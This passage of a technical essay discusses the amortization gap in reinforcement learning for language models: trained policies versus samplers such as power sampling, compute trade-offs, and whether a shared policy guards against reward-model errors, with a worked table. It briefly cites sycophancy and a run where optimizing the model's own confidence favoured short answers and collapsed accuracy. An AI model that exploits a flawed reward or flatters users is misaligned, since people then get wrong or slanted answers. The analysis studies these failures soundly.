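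*Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that writes formal mathematical proofs. The model attempts a problem and its lemmas, and if the problem is still unsolved, it retrains on traces of its own search. With the same search budget, the retrained model solved difficult problems that the base model had not. However, retraining on traces is not KL-regularized RL, and total compute may differ even when the search budget is the same.

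All three support the claim that updating weights for one problem can achieve more than sampling from fixed weights. None trains one model on many such problems for comparison, so the benefit may come from practice on an unfamiliar problem rather than from undoing a compromise between prompts.

### Trained policies and samplers compared

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compare RL on mathematics problems with two methods that leave the weights alone. Beam search looks for the response that the base model considers most probable. Power sampling uses a Markov chain to sample from the base model's distribution raised to a power $\alpha$ above 1. That distribution is a tilted target of an unusual kind:

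$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \quad\text{with}\quad r = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x), \quad \beta = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}$$

The reward here is the model's own confidence, not correctness.

With two 3-billion-parameter models, both methods improved on ordinary sampling and were sometimes competitive with RL. RL reached 66.9 percent on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 51.5 percent with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On harder contest problems with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, beam search and power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling, and RL did best.

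This is good evidence that a reward for correctness adds something that confidence can't, but it is weak evidence about the amortization gap. The main RL runs had no KL penalty, so they had no tilted target, and power sampling's target didn't depend on correctness. In further runs with a penalty, accuracy and stability improved as $\beta$ fell, but the reference was the base model raised to a power, so the target again differed from the usual one.

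Whether training or sampling takes less compute depends on how many answers the model will give. Suppose a training run takes as much compute as generating a million responses, and a sampler needs 100 draws per answer. The sampler makes 99 more draws per answer than the trained policy, so training takes less compute overall after about 10,000 answers. Test-time training can't spread its compute over many answers in this way, so it is better suited to a valuable open problem than to an everyday question.

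### Whether a closer match is better

A shortfall may sometimes be useful because limiting an encoder can protect it and its decoder from overfitting. In the MNIST experiments of *Amortized Inference Regularization*, a larger encoder lowered the test log-likelihood from −86.93 to −87.43 nats and widened the encoder's total gap on test images from 8.54 to 11.32. Adding noise to the encoder's input raised the log-likelihood to −86.46 and narrowed the gap to 6.34. On Omniglot, the noise improved the likelihood but widened the gap slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56, and too much noise made the models underfit.

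The noise makes similar images share a posterior. If the true posteriors belong to the encoder's family, the best noisy encoder outputs the normalized geometric mean of the posteriors of nearby images, with closer images weighted more heavily. The same rule applies to prompts that a policy can't tell apart, as described in the fourth section. The method therefore deliberately creates an amortization gap on the training data to get better results on new data.

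Only part of this argument applies to language models, because RL with a fixed reward and reference policy has no decoder to protect. But averaging over similar prompts could still help if the reward model makes independent errors on them.

Suppose two equally common prompts each have responses A and B. The reference policy makes the responses equally likely, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The shared policy has one weight. The last two columns give the average true reward, counting B's reward as zero.

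| Reward model's score for A, minus B | True score for A, minus B | Exact targets: true reward | Shared policy: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.305 | 0.366 |
| 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.647 | 0.366 |
| −0.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

In the first row, the reward model's errors cancel, and the shared policy does better than the exact targets. In the second row, the same scores are correct and the prompts need different responses, so the shared policy loses almost half the reward. Training is identical in these two cases, so it cannot distinguish an error from a real difference. In the last row, the reward model makes the same mistake on both prompts, and sharing the weight gives no protection.

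The last kind of mistake is more worrying because people's consistent biases can produce it, as in the sycophancy that Shapira and colleagues studied. Mittal and colleagues give an extreme example of a flawed objective. They used RL to maximize the base model's own confidence, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on MATH500 fell from 63.5 percent at its best checkpoint to 19.6 percent at the end of training. The objective favoured short responses because each additional token lowers the probability of the whole response. A policy that optimized this objective less fully would have been much more accurate.

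The amortization gap is not necessarily a good safeguard against a flawed reward. It is largest where prompts share features and need different responses, which may not be where the reward is least reliable. In the experiment by Mittal and colleagues, correcting the flaw directly worked better than leaving the outcome to chance. When they removed the end-of-text token from the confidence score and fixed the length, the final accuracy was 60.0 percent. A trainer who distrusts the reward can also raise $\beta$, which keeps the target closer to the reference policy on every prompt. In the last row of the table, raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 2 increases the probability of the better response from 0.269 to 0.438, while correcting the reward at the original $\beta$ increases it to 0.731.
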